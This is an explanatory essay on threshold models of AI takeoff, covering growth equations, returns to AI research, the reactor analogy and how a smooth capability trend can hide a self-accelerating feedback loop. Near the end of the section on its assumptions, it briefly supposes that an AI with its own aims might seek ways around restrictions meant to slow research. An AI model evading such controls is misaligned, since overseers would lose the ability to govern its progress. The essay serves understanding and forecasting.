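# Threshold models of AI takeoff: whether a steady trend can end in a sudden rise in capability

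## What takeoff means and how growth can speed itself up

AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. People who study it disagree about how long it would take. The reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the debate, uses "soft takeoff" for a transition of years or decades and "hard takeoff" for one of minutes, days or months.

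Many charts of AI progress show capability rising fairly steadily from year to year. Researchers use threshold models to study whether a sudden explosion could still follow. In these models, compute and capability rise steadily until a critical condition is met, after which progress speeds itself up. The idea dates from the 1960s, and later work has tried to fill a gap in its first well-known statement.

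### Good's argument and its missing step

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later set out the reasoning as a chain in which human-level AI arrives first, then AI smarter than any person, and soon after that AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. A disaster or a decision to stop could break the chain. It could also break because a better designer helps only if the next design is not too much harder than the last. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to only a 5%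 gain in the next generation, then 2.5% in the one after, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a better machine, as Good said, yet the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this as the central open problem and calls it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further an AI improves when it uses its improved thinking to improve itself. In a "fizzle", each extra unit of performance requires exponentially more computing, so millions of copies of a genius achieve only slightly more than one. In a "combustion", AI joins an economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth quickens gradually. The case for an "explosion" is that human evolution did not need ever longer stretches of selection to produce large gains in thinking, and that an AI could reinvest its inventions in a bigger or faster brain,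 which people have never been able to do. These considerations are suggestive but don't establish a number, so Yudkowsky asked for explicit curves of return on investment that evidence could rule out.

### Speed, continuity and acceleration

Disputes about "fast takeoff" often conflate three properties that can occur separately. Speed is how much capability rises in a given amount of calendar time. Continuity means capability doesn't jump, so every intermediate level exists for at least a while. Acceleration means the growth rate itself keeps rising.

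A quantity that doubles every week grows continuously, passing through every level, yet after three months it is about 8,000 times larger. It does not accelerate in the sense used here, because its growth rate stays at one doubling a week. By contrast, a laboratory could release a system 30% better than anything before it and then make almost no progress for a decade, which would be a jump within a slow trend. A smooth chart is therefore evidence against big jumps in the period it covers, but it does not limit how fast growth could be later. The LessWrong definition of hard takeoff, a fast and abrupt increase, combines two separate properties, speed and abruptness.

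In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) separate five questions: how suddenly AI research passes from people to machines, how much faster the first machine-driven period is, whether progress then accelerates, how fast it eventually gets, and where it stops. They also point out that a feedback loop does not by itself produce acceleration. An economy can turn output into machinery that makes more output for a century and still grow at a constant rate. Acceleration requires each doubling to take less time than the one before, even though each doubling adds twice as much as the last.

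World population growth sped itself up for a long time. By Davidson and colleagues' rough figures, the doubling from 200 million people took 1,100 years, and the following doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people meant more farmers and more people inventing better ways to farm. The curve is steep but has no jump. Davidson and colleagues say that such acceleration is always part of an S-shaped curve, because returns eventually fall as a process nears its physical limits.

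### Three regimes of growth

A short equation covers the possibilities:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of capability on some scale, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant. The growth exponent p sets how strongly the rate of improvement depends on the current level.

When p is below one, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. Progress may continue forever (in a straight line at p = 0, along a quadratic curve at p = ½), but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p equals one, the percentage growth rate is constant and the curve is exponential. When p is above one, the percentage growth rate rises with A, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Starting from A = 1, that date is 1/((p − 1)k).

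The regimes differ little at first. Suppose, for example, that A starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year in all of them.

| Years elapsed | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

After one year the values are within 1% of each other, and any realistic measurement error would hide the difference. At nine years the p = 2 curve is at 10 and the others are between 2 and 2.5. The p = 2 curve has no kink, and its exponent never changes. So a smooth record doesn't rule out an explosion, even in a model without a threshold.

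The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) interprets the singularity as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before that date. The model can still be useful if it fits better than an exponential over a wide range of capability. Ord also shows that the power law is a special choice, since other growth laws, such as dA/dt = A log A, produce growth that is eventually faster than any exponential but never reaches a singularity.

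### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave the best-known example of growth with p above one. In Ord's simplified telling, computing speed doubles every two years while human engineers do the work. Once AI takes over the engineering, the first doubling still takes two years, but the AI engineers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year and the fourth three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If speed starts at 1, it is 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half. These points lie exactly on the curve 4/(4 − t), which solves the growth equation with p = 2.

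The example assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of engineering work. If each needs one and a half times as much as the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, which add up to eight years instead of four. If each needs twice as much, the engineers' extra speed only offsets the extra work, and every doubling takes two years. If each needs three times as much, the doublings take 2, 3, 4.5 years and so on. The engineers keep getting faster in all of these cases, so Good's missing step is to show which one applies.

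Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing would halve every four years, and every two years once the artificial research community was as large as the human one. Chalmers traces the more familiar "two years, one year, six months" wording to a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. Solomonoff's equations also included money. If yearly spending is enough to match the whole human computer science community in one year at starting prices, the equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget they take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51. Cutting spending a hundredfold thus makes the wait less than five times as long, because the feedback drives most of the growth. Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and predicted only that growth would be at least a hundredfold.

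Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion. Engineers can become faster without becoming more intelligent, and either explosion could happen without the other.

### The research equation

Economists have a standard way to describe how hard the next discovery is. The pace of discovery depends on how many researchers are at work, but twice as many researchers produce less than twice the progress, since some of them duplicate each other's efforts. It also depends on how much people have already found, because the easy ideas tend to go first. In symbols:

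dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most one, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At λ = 1, doubling the staff doubles the pace, while at λ = ½ it raises the pace by only 41%. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A grows. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate a fixed staff can achieve.

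The economist Charles Jones introduced this form in 1995 to explain ordinary technological progress. With a fixed number of researchers, it cannot produce even exponential growth. Jones explained the exponential growth in technology by arguing that the number of researchers had also been growing exponentially.

AI changes what L is. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute is needed to reach a given level of capability, and suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = CA. Putting that into the equation gives

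dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

which is the earlier growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β, and p is above one whenever λ exceeds β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, p is 1.2 and growth accelerates. Swap the two numbers and p is 0.8, so growth slows. Solomonoff's example has λ = 1 and β = 0, about as favourable a pair as anyone could pick.

Ord objects that the equation describes a labour explosion more than an intelligence explosion, because it yields more AI researchers of the same quality. That makes it something like a lower bound, since a laboratory could also work on making the researchers smarter, but it doesn't model the scenario Good described.

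### What the charts measure

Applying any of this requires a numerical measure of capability. A common one is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when an AI has a 50% chance of completing it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of success rate against human time. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

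The figure does not measure how long an AI can work alone, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. METR (2026) stressed this in a January note that also warned readers against overstating the figure's precision. In May 2026, METR called readings above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

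Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor can also mean very different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes as task length rises from 2 minutes to 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A series of models improving at a steady rate would seem to speed up as its time horizon moved through the 2-to-30-minute range.

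The other common measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time, so it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. Barry (2026) gave the index better-founded estimates of uncertainty in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in early November 2026, with a score of 174.

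The shape of the curve depends on which such scale one chooses. A post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) uses chess to cast doubt on Good's argument. Over more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially while the ratings of chess programs rose in a straight line, which looks like strongly diminishing returns. But Ord notes that the Elo rating is logarithmic. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the same history is exponential when plotted as odds of winning. We can't tell from the chess record whether returns diminish without first deciding which scale matters for designing better machines.

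If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm, but other changes of scale can remove the singularity. Ord gives the example of the average time a machine runs between errors. Raising reliability per step from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, makes the average run ten times longer. At 100% the run becomes infinite, although the machine has only stopped making one kind of mistake. The time horizon resembles this measure, so even an infinite time horizon would show only perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR sets.

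### Two places for a threshold

One possible threshold is the point at which feedback becomes strong enough that an improvement in AI, fed back into research, leads to a further improvement at least as large. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, but warns that the comparison is not an argument about AI. Enrico Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After one more pull, of twelve inches, it kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down. Each neutron now led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, up from slightly less than one. Steadily rising automation could similarly take AI research past its threshold without any single model being a breakthrough.

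The threshold could also lie in ability itself. Even if the research loop is no stronger than before, one more modest gain in skill might let AI do a large set of tasks that were all just out of reach. The usual precedent is that humans can do far more than chimpanzees despite a small genetic difference. A capability index could rise in a straight line through this second kind of threshold, because it tracks skill rather than what that skill makes possible.

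## The view that progress sustains itself once AI does the research

So far, AI has improved because people kept increasing the effort they put into it. The research equation implies that if the laboratories froze their research staff and their stock of chips, software would keep improving, but each doubling would take longer than the last because the remaining ideas would be harder to find.

Some researchers expect progress to sustain itself once AI systems do the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. The loop speeds up or dies down depending on how much research labour each improvement adds. People who hold this view often explain it by analogy with the first nuclear reactor.

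### The reactor comparison

The comparison appeared in Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), five years before *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape, some are absorbed by other materials, and some split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from each split that cause another split.

Suppose a stray neutron starts a chain in a pile with k at 0.9. On average it leads to 0.9 neutrons in the next generation, then 0.81, then 0.73, and so on, for a total of 10 neutrons, counting the first. With k at 0.99 the total is 100, at 0.999 it is 1,000, and once k reaches one it has no limit. Uranium gives off a few stray neutrons all the time, so below this threshold the neutron count settles at a steady level, as it did after each of Fermi's early pulls on the rod.

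A change as small as adding one layer of bricks, or pulling a control rod out another foot, can carry a pile across that line by raising k from 0.9994 to 1.0006. Fermi expected the 57th layer to have a much larger effect than the earlier ones, because his team took readings as the pile grew and turned them into an index that would fall to one at the threshold. The index was 390 at the 15th layer and 149 at the 36th, and Fermi calculated that it would reach one between the 56th and the 57th.

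The US Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, an official history of the experiment, gives the same k of 1.0006 and the same running time of 28 minutes. At one doubling every two minutes, that makes fourteen doublings, or about a 16,000-fold increase. Yet the reactor was generating only about half a watt, barely enough for a small light bulb. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* explains that the comparison concerns a pile going from inert to reactive, which is commonly confused with the jump in explosive power from ordinary bombs to atomic ones.

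The reaction in the pile also grew slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from fragments that decay some time after the split. Without these late neutrons, k would have been 0.9946, below the threshold, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. Yudkowsky points out that if the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. That is 1,200 times faster for the same gain per generation, because each generation would have been shorter. For AI, the corresponding delay is the time it takes to build and train the next system.

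One difference between a pile and AI research matters a lot for takeoff. Adding neutrons to a pile doesn't change k, so above the threshold the count sustains its own growth, but at a constant percentage rate. In AI research the return on an improvement can change, since the researchers become more capable while the remaining problems become harder. A second difference, which Yudkowsky conceded in 2008, is that neutrons do the same thing over and over, whereas nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. AI progress is therefore unlikely to follow a smooth curve that someone could calculate in advance. One could still ask about the average return over many improvements, but Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that nobody understands the algorithms of thought well enough to make the kind of prediction Fermi made when he calculated the layer at which the pile would reach the threshold.

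### How a steady trend produces a turn

AI labour can greatly speed up research even if it keeps growing at a steady rate. Suppose human research labour stays at 1, while AI labour starts at 1% of that and grows tenfold a year through better software and more chips. The last column of the table shows how fast research would go compared with people working alone, assuming λ is 0.6 and ideas have not yet become harder to find.

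| Year | AI labour | Total labour | AI share | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1% | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 91% | 4.2 |
| 4 | 100 | 101 | 99% | 16 |

Total labour rises by 9% in the first year and more than ninefold in the fourth. On a logarithmic chart, AI labour would be a straight line throughout. The sudden rise in the total comes from adding a fast-growing quantity to a constant one that is much larger at first. It doesn't require any feedback, because the example assumes the tenfold growth.

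The example also treats AI and human labour as interchangeable, so that ten units of AI labour can replace ten people at anything they do. If some tasks still need people, those tasks limit the total, and the turn comes later or is weaker. People can partly make up for this by moving to the tasks AI can't do. Once AI handles 95% of tasks, the same staff can put twenty times as much effort into the remaining 5%.

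That last calculation comes from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who make the most detailed case for this view in the research group Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They also explain why AI labour could overtake human labour by such a wide margin. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a leading model can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. In 2025 Eth and Davidson put the number at probably hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second, and expected many millions within a few years.

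The number of copies the chips can run rises with the size of the training run. DeepMind published a scaling rule in 2022 under which the best size for a model grows with the square root of the computing used to train it. A company with a hundred times more computing would train a model ten times larger, and each copy would need ten times as much computing to run, so the company's chips could run ten times as many copies as before.

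At first, these copies may not each do as much as a human researcher. Early systems might need thousands of seconds to do the hardest research that an expert does in one second, so ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect this handicap to shrink quickly. They estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, which means that the same task needs only a quarter as much computation after a year. So even if the first systems to fully automate research were weak and expensive to run, they argue, AI would soon contribute far more research labour than people do. Their argument relies on ordinary efficiency improvements, not on a sudden jump in ability.

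### The condition for acceleration

A large workforce makes research faster but does not by itself make it keep speeding up. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β, so progress accelerates if λ exceeds β, or equivalently if λ/β > 1.

This ratio is r, the returns to research. To see why it measures returns, divide the research equation, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), by A. The result is the percentage growth rate of software:

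growth rate = δ L^λ A^(−β)

Software's growth rate holds steady only if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, where L is research labour and A is the level of software. This means λ times the growth rate of labour must equal β times the growth rate of software. Software then grows r = λ/β times as fast as labour, so each doubling of labour brings r doublings of software.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2. Laboratories that expand their research labour by 25% a year then improve software by 30% a year, for as long as they keep expanding at that rate. Once AI does the research, software that improves by 30% a year supplies 30% more labour a year on the same chips. Only 25% is needed to hold the pace steady, so software improves faster, which in turn makes labour grow faster. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8, and keeping software growth at 30% takes 37.5% more labour each year. The AI researchers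 supply only 30%, so progress slows.

In this model r is constant. If r is 1.2, growth is steady while hiring determines how fast research labour grows, and it accelerates once AI does the research, because better software then adds to that labour. If r really is the same before and after the threshold, researchers can estimate it in advance from the record of human research. Eth and Davidson did this and judged that r is probably above one.

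AI progress feeds back into research more strongly as AI does more of the work. If AI and human labour are interchangeable, as before, software that is 10% more efficient adds only 0.1% to total research labour when AI supplies 1% of it, 5% when AI supplies half, and 9.9% when AI supplies 99%. If r is above one, then at some point as AI's share rises, each improvement starts to add enough labour to offset the greater difficulty of the next one.

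In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu show that growth generally becomes explosive in standard economic models of research-driven growth once people can increase the supply of labour by reinvesting what it produces. Companies can already use their profits to add machines, but they can't increase the number of people, a limit that AI would remove if it substituted well for workers. Erdil and Besiroglu find that these models explain both recent and distant economic history reasonably well, including the roughly constant growth rates of modern times. This gives the view some support from outside the study of AI, though they acknowledge that evidence for choosing between growth theories is scarce.

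### How gradual the acceleration can be

When r is above one, growth accelerates, but the acceleration can be slow. Each time A doubles, its percentage growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. In the table, λ is fixed at 0.6 and the unit of time is the length of the first doubling.

| r | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
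|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 111% | 16.7 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 93% | 7.5 | about 15 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 76% | 3.9 | about 4 |

At r = 1.2, the second doubling is only 7% shorter than the first. The doubling time halves only after ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times more efficient. If the first doubling took six months, those ten would take almost four years, and in the model the infinitely many that follow would take roughly another four. At r = 3, the whole series would take about two years. Both cases are explosions in the mathematical sense, but at r = 1.2 a laboratory would have years of fairly ordinary progress after it crossed the threshold.

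The ratio between the lengths of successive doublings depends on λ as well as r. Eth and Davidson leave out duplicated work, which sets λ to one, so the length of their doublings changes faster. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, instead of 76%. They acknowledge that this exaggerates the effect of r, but they expect AI researchers to duplicate less work than human researchers do, because copies of one system can share knowledge in ways that people can't.

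Eth and Davidson suppose that the first software doubling after full automation takes a month. They count an improvement in ability as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. With r at 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series takes less than three months. With r at 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows in that case, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems when they wrote, even though that improvement also drew on a growing supply of chips.

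Progress could start much faster still and then fizzle. If the first doubling took three days and r were 0.9, the first year would bring about thirty doublings, or five years of progress at the 2025 rate. The second year would bring about a year and a half of progress at that rate, and the third about one year. Fast progress just after automation is therefore weak evidence that r is above one. To tell, one would have to check whether each doubling took less time than the last.

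### The assumptions that carry the argument

The model assumes that a doubling of research effort produces the same number of software doublings however much research has already been done. Eth and Davidson offer several reasons. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so steady progress requires ever more effort. A typical new idea improves software by a certain percentage, so a steady flow of ideas produces exponential growth. Over several decades, transistors and solar panels became cheaper by a regular percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, while research spending on them also grew exponentially. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, and none of it comes from research that AI did alone. They consider this assumption one of the likelier sources of an error that would overturn their result.

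Their way of counting doublings partly answers Ord's objection that the equation describes more researchers but not better ones, because it also counts a smarter system as progress. But it treats a smarter system as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary researchers. If no number of ordinary researchers could match one exceptional mind on some problem, that equivalence fails, and the model would understate what smarter systems could do.

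The equation also leaves out some obstacles. Labour is the only research input that grows in the equation, but researchers also need compute for experiments, and with a fixed stock of chips they would have to share that compute among many more ideas. The equation also treats every improvement as taking effect at once, whereas a laboratory may need months to train a new model. Ord shows that if each new generation takes a fixed time to produce, there can be no singularity, however large the improvements become. Eth and Davidson expect both obstacles to slow progress but think more efficient experiments and training runs could plausibly get around them. They also expect r to fall eventually, as software approaches the limits of what a given set of chips can do.

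People might hold the loop near its threshold on purpose. Eth and Davidson compare this to COVID, when many countries tightened restrictions as infections rose and relaxed them as infections fell, so that for long periods each case led to about one more. Governments could similarly slow AI research whenever it began to accelerate out of control. Yudkowsky's reactor is a poor guide to how well that would work, as he noted in 2013, because uranium does not resist the control rod, while an AI with its own aims might look for ways around a restriction.

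### Feedback through chips

Holding the stock of chips fixed isolates what software can do alone, but AI could also help design and make chips. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops, through software, chip technology and chip production. They estimate the chance that each could sustain acceleration without the others at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are rough judgements about what is technically possible, and they leave out regulation and other human decisions that could slow progress.

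When several loops run together, their returns add up. If r were 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chip technology, neither loop could sustain acceleration alone, but the combined r of 1.3 would be enough. Davidson and colleagues therefore raise their estimate to about 75% for software and chip technology together, and to about 90% when chip production joins them. A takeoff that depends on chip production would also need robots and factories, so the case for a very fast takeoff depends mainly on the software loop.

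*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to a network of industries in which research in one raises productivity in others. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not reverse that result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

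## Why the threshold can be crossed before any speed-up is visible

When AI does all the research and r is 1.2, the second doubling of software takes 93% as long as the first. A laboratory could easily miss this 7% drop, because one lucky idea or one late training run might change the doubling time by more. This simple model also assumes that research is already fully automated, so it leaves out the approach to the threshold, when some of what AI contributes is lost before it reaches the next system. A 2026 model of AI research as a feedback loop also covers the approach.

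### The parts of the loop

In the model, capability x runs from 0 (today) to a ceiling of 1. Laboratories' baseline research pace is how fast x would rise with today's AI and today's level of difficulty. More researchers, money or compute raise this pace.

Better AI speeds research up further. The recursive gain, g, measures the strength of this effect. When x rises by 0.01, research becomes about g percent faster, provided the whole improvement reaches the next system. Usually only part of it does, because an idea from an AI researcher has to pass evaluation, fit in with the laboratory's other work, and get through training and deployment before it improves the next AI researcher. In the model, the fraction that gets through, s, starts at one half and approaches one as AI improves.

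Research also gets harder as capability, x, rises. Each further 0.01 of capability slows research by h percent, where h, the difficulty rate, equals 2/(1 − x). The rate is 2 at the start, 4 halfway up the scale and 10 at x = 0.8. Finally, an improvement takes half a year to affect research, while the added difficulty slows it immediately.

The recursive reproduction number compares the feedback that gets through with the growth in difficulty:

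R = g × s / h

Suppose g is 3 and x has reached 0.2. The surviving fraction is then 0.88 and the difficulty rate is 2.5. The next 0.01 of capability makes research 2.64% faster through feedback and 2.5% slower through difficulty. R is therefore 1.06, which means that feedback now slightly outweighs difficulty.

### The link with returns to research

In the fully automated case R turns out to be the same thing as r. The derivation is original to this text and takes only a few lines. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the research equation is dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β). Let x = ln A, so that equal steps in x are equal percentage gains in software. Then dx/dt is (dA/dt)/A, which gives

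dx/dt = δ C^λ × e^(λx) × e^(−βx)

The first factor, δ C^λ, is the baseline pace. The second is the feedback, with a gain of λ, and the third is the growing difficulty, at a rate of β. In this case nothing gets lost on the way to the next system and there is no delay, so s is 1 and

R = λ × 1 / β = r

If only a fraction s of each improvement survives, R is s times r. With r at 1.2, AI research crosses the threshold of R = 1 only when s exceeds 83%. A laboratory could therefore have favourable returns to research and still be below the threshold because its testing and training process loses too much of what its AI systems find.

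Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find the same threshold of one, but they apply it to the product of three responses: the returns to research, how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. In the fully automated case above, the last two multiply to one, so the product of all three is r. Separating the three is useful because researchers can try to measure each one without knowing exactly how people and AI systems combine in research.

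### Faster research on the same side of the threshold

The baseline pace does not appear in the formula for R. If a laboratory doubled its baseline pace by hiring more researchers and buying more chips, then with no delay it would reach every level of capability in half the time, but R at each level would not change. Spending can therefore produce years of rapid progress without any self-amplification, and research on a modest budget can be above the threshold while its progress still looks slow.

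Extra compute could still move the threshold indirectly. For example, if it let a laboratory test more of its AI systems' ideas, a larger fraction of those ideas would survive. The formula rules out only the direct effect of doing the same research on a larger scale.

The model's main scenarios differ only in their recursive gain. The lower mark, x = 0.5, represents human-level AI, and the upper mark, x = 0.8, represents AI far beyond that level. The second column follows from the formula for R, and the other columns are in years.

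| Recursive gain | Highest R | Time to lower mark | Time to upper mark | Time between marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 0.5, research never comes near the threshold, yet the upper mark is reached 22 years earlier than it would be without feedback. Feedback that fades still speeds up progress, because each improvement makes the next few somewhat easier.

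With a gain of 3, R passes one when x is about 0.11 and drops back below one at about 0.30, well before the lower mark. Capability takes a little under five years to cover that stretch, and the pace of progress rises by less than 2% in that time, so the line would look straight on a chart. Without feedback, the growing difficulty of research would have slowed progress by 38% over the same stretch. The feedback prevents that slowdown, but nobody could tell this from the chart without knowing how quickly research was getting harder.

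A gain of 6 puts research above the threshold from the start, because R is 1.5 on the first day. Solving the equation year by year shows that progress still slows slightly at first, since difficulty grows at once while the feedback arrives half a year late. Progress is 4% faster than at the start after two years, 13% faster after three and 42% faster after five. Observers who saw a 4% change after two years would have little reason to suspect anything unusual, yet AI would pass both marks within the next decade, less than three years apart.

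With a gain of 15, AI goes from the lower mark to the upper one in less time than the half-year delay. So every improvement that helped research during that period happened before AI reached the lower mark. If the delay were zero and everything else stayed the same, AI would get from one mark to the other in about five days. The delay doesn't appear in R, so it doesn't affect whether improvements amplify, but in this case it determines nearly all of the timing.

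### How much of this is assumed

The quantities in R are all assumed rather than measured. The four gains are round numbers chosen to produce different kinds of behaviour. The positions of the two marks, the rule for difficulty and the speed at which the surviving fraction rises are also assumptions, and the half-year delay is only a plausible value. The baseline pace was set so that AI without feedback would reach the lower mark in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys.

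The 72 years between the marks follow from the assumed rule for difficulty. Without feedback, progress at the upper mark is 25 times slower than at the start. In the run that takes 2.7 years, the average pace between the marks is about 2.7 times the pace at the start, so most of the contrast with 72 years comes from feedback cancelling the assumed slowdown. The contrast would be smaller with a gentler rule for difficulty. The scenarios are good evidence that a record can be smooth even above the threshold, but they don't show how likely that is.

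Difficulty rises without limit as x nears the ceiling at 1, so every run must eventually fall back below the threshold. A new architecture or training method could raise the ceiling, which would lower the difficulty rate at the current level of capability and might bring R above one again. AI research could then go through several bursts, each ending as researchers exhausted the gains from the latest breakthrough.

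A shortage of hardware could also hide a crossing. In one version of the model, AI at the upper mark needs a hundred times as much computing as AI at the lower mark, and the available computing grows by about a quarter each year. If laboratories have eight times the computing they need when they reach the lower mark, hardware never limits them. If they have only twice what they need, hardware becomes the limit before they reach the upper mark, and the software would then improve faster than anyone could put it to use. R at each level of capability is the same in both cases.

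### Looking at the return instead of the pace

The pace of progress is a poor guide near the threshold, so it is more useful to estimate how much each improvement in AI speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues did this roughly, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that acceleration can sustain itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, or 0.6 of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and they also see evidence that the gain per point has been rising.

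Even an acceleration might not be visible outside the laboratories. The feedback loop depends on AI getting better at improving algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that this narrow skill could improve faster than the broader abilities that matter to the economy. Researchers can quickly check whether a change makes a program run faster, so such work is well suited to training AI. Much other work can't be checked as quickly, or provides too little data to learn from. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while economic growth barely changed, at least for a time.

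A laboratory could also make the opposite mistake: it could see its progress speed up sharply and conclude that it had crossed the threshold for good, when AI had only improved the part of the work it was good at. Suppose a training run has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Reducing that stage's compute use tenfold cuts the total by 45%. Reducing it a further thousandfold cuts the total by only about another 5% of the original amount, because the other stage hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary speed-ups growth spurts, and they can satisfy the condition for self-sustaining acceleration while they last.

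### Laboratories that cross the threshold together

Laboratories learn from each other through publications, products and people who change jobs, so a feedback loop can run through several of them. For example, if there are two laboratories, A and B, each unit of improvement at one might produce a further 0.8 units there in the next round and 0.4 units at the other.

| | From an improvement at A | From an improvement at B |
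|---|---|---|
| Return at A | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Return at B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Alone, each laboratory is below the threshold, and an improvement of 1 shrinks to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 over the next three rounds. Together, an improvement of 1 at A leads to 0.8 at A and 0.4 at B in the next round. Those improvements lead to 0.80 at A and 0.64 at B, and then to 0.90 and 0.83. The combined total grows by 20% a round, from 1 to 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73.

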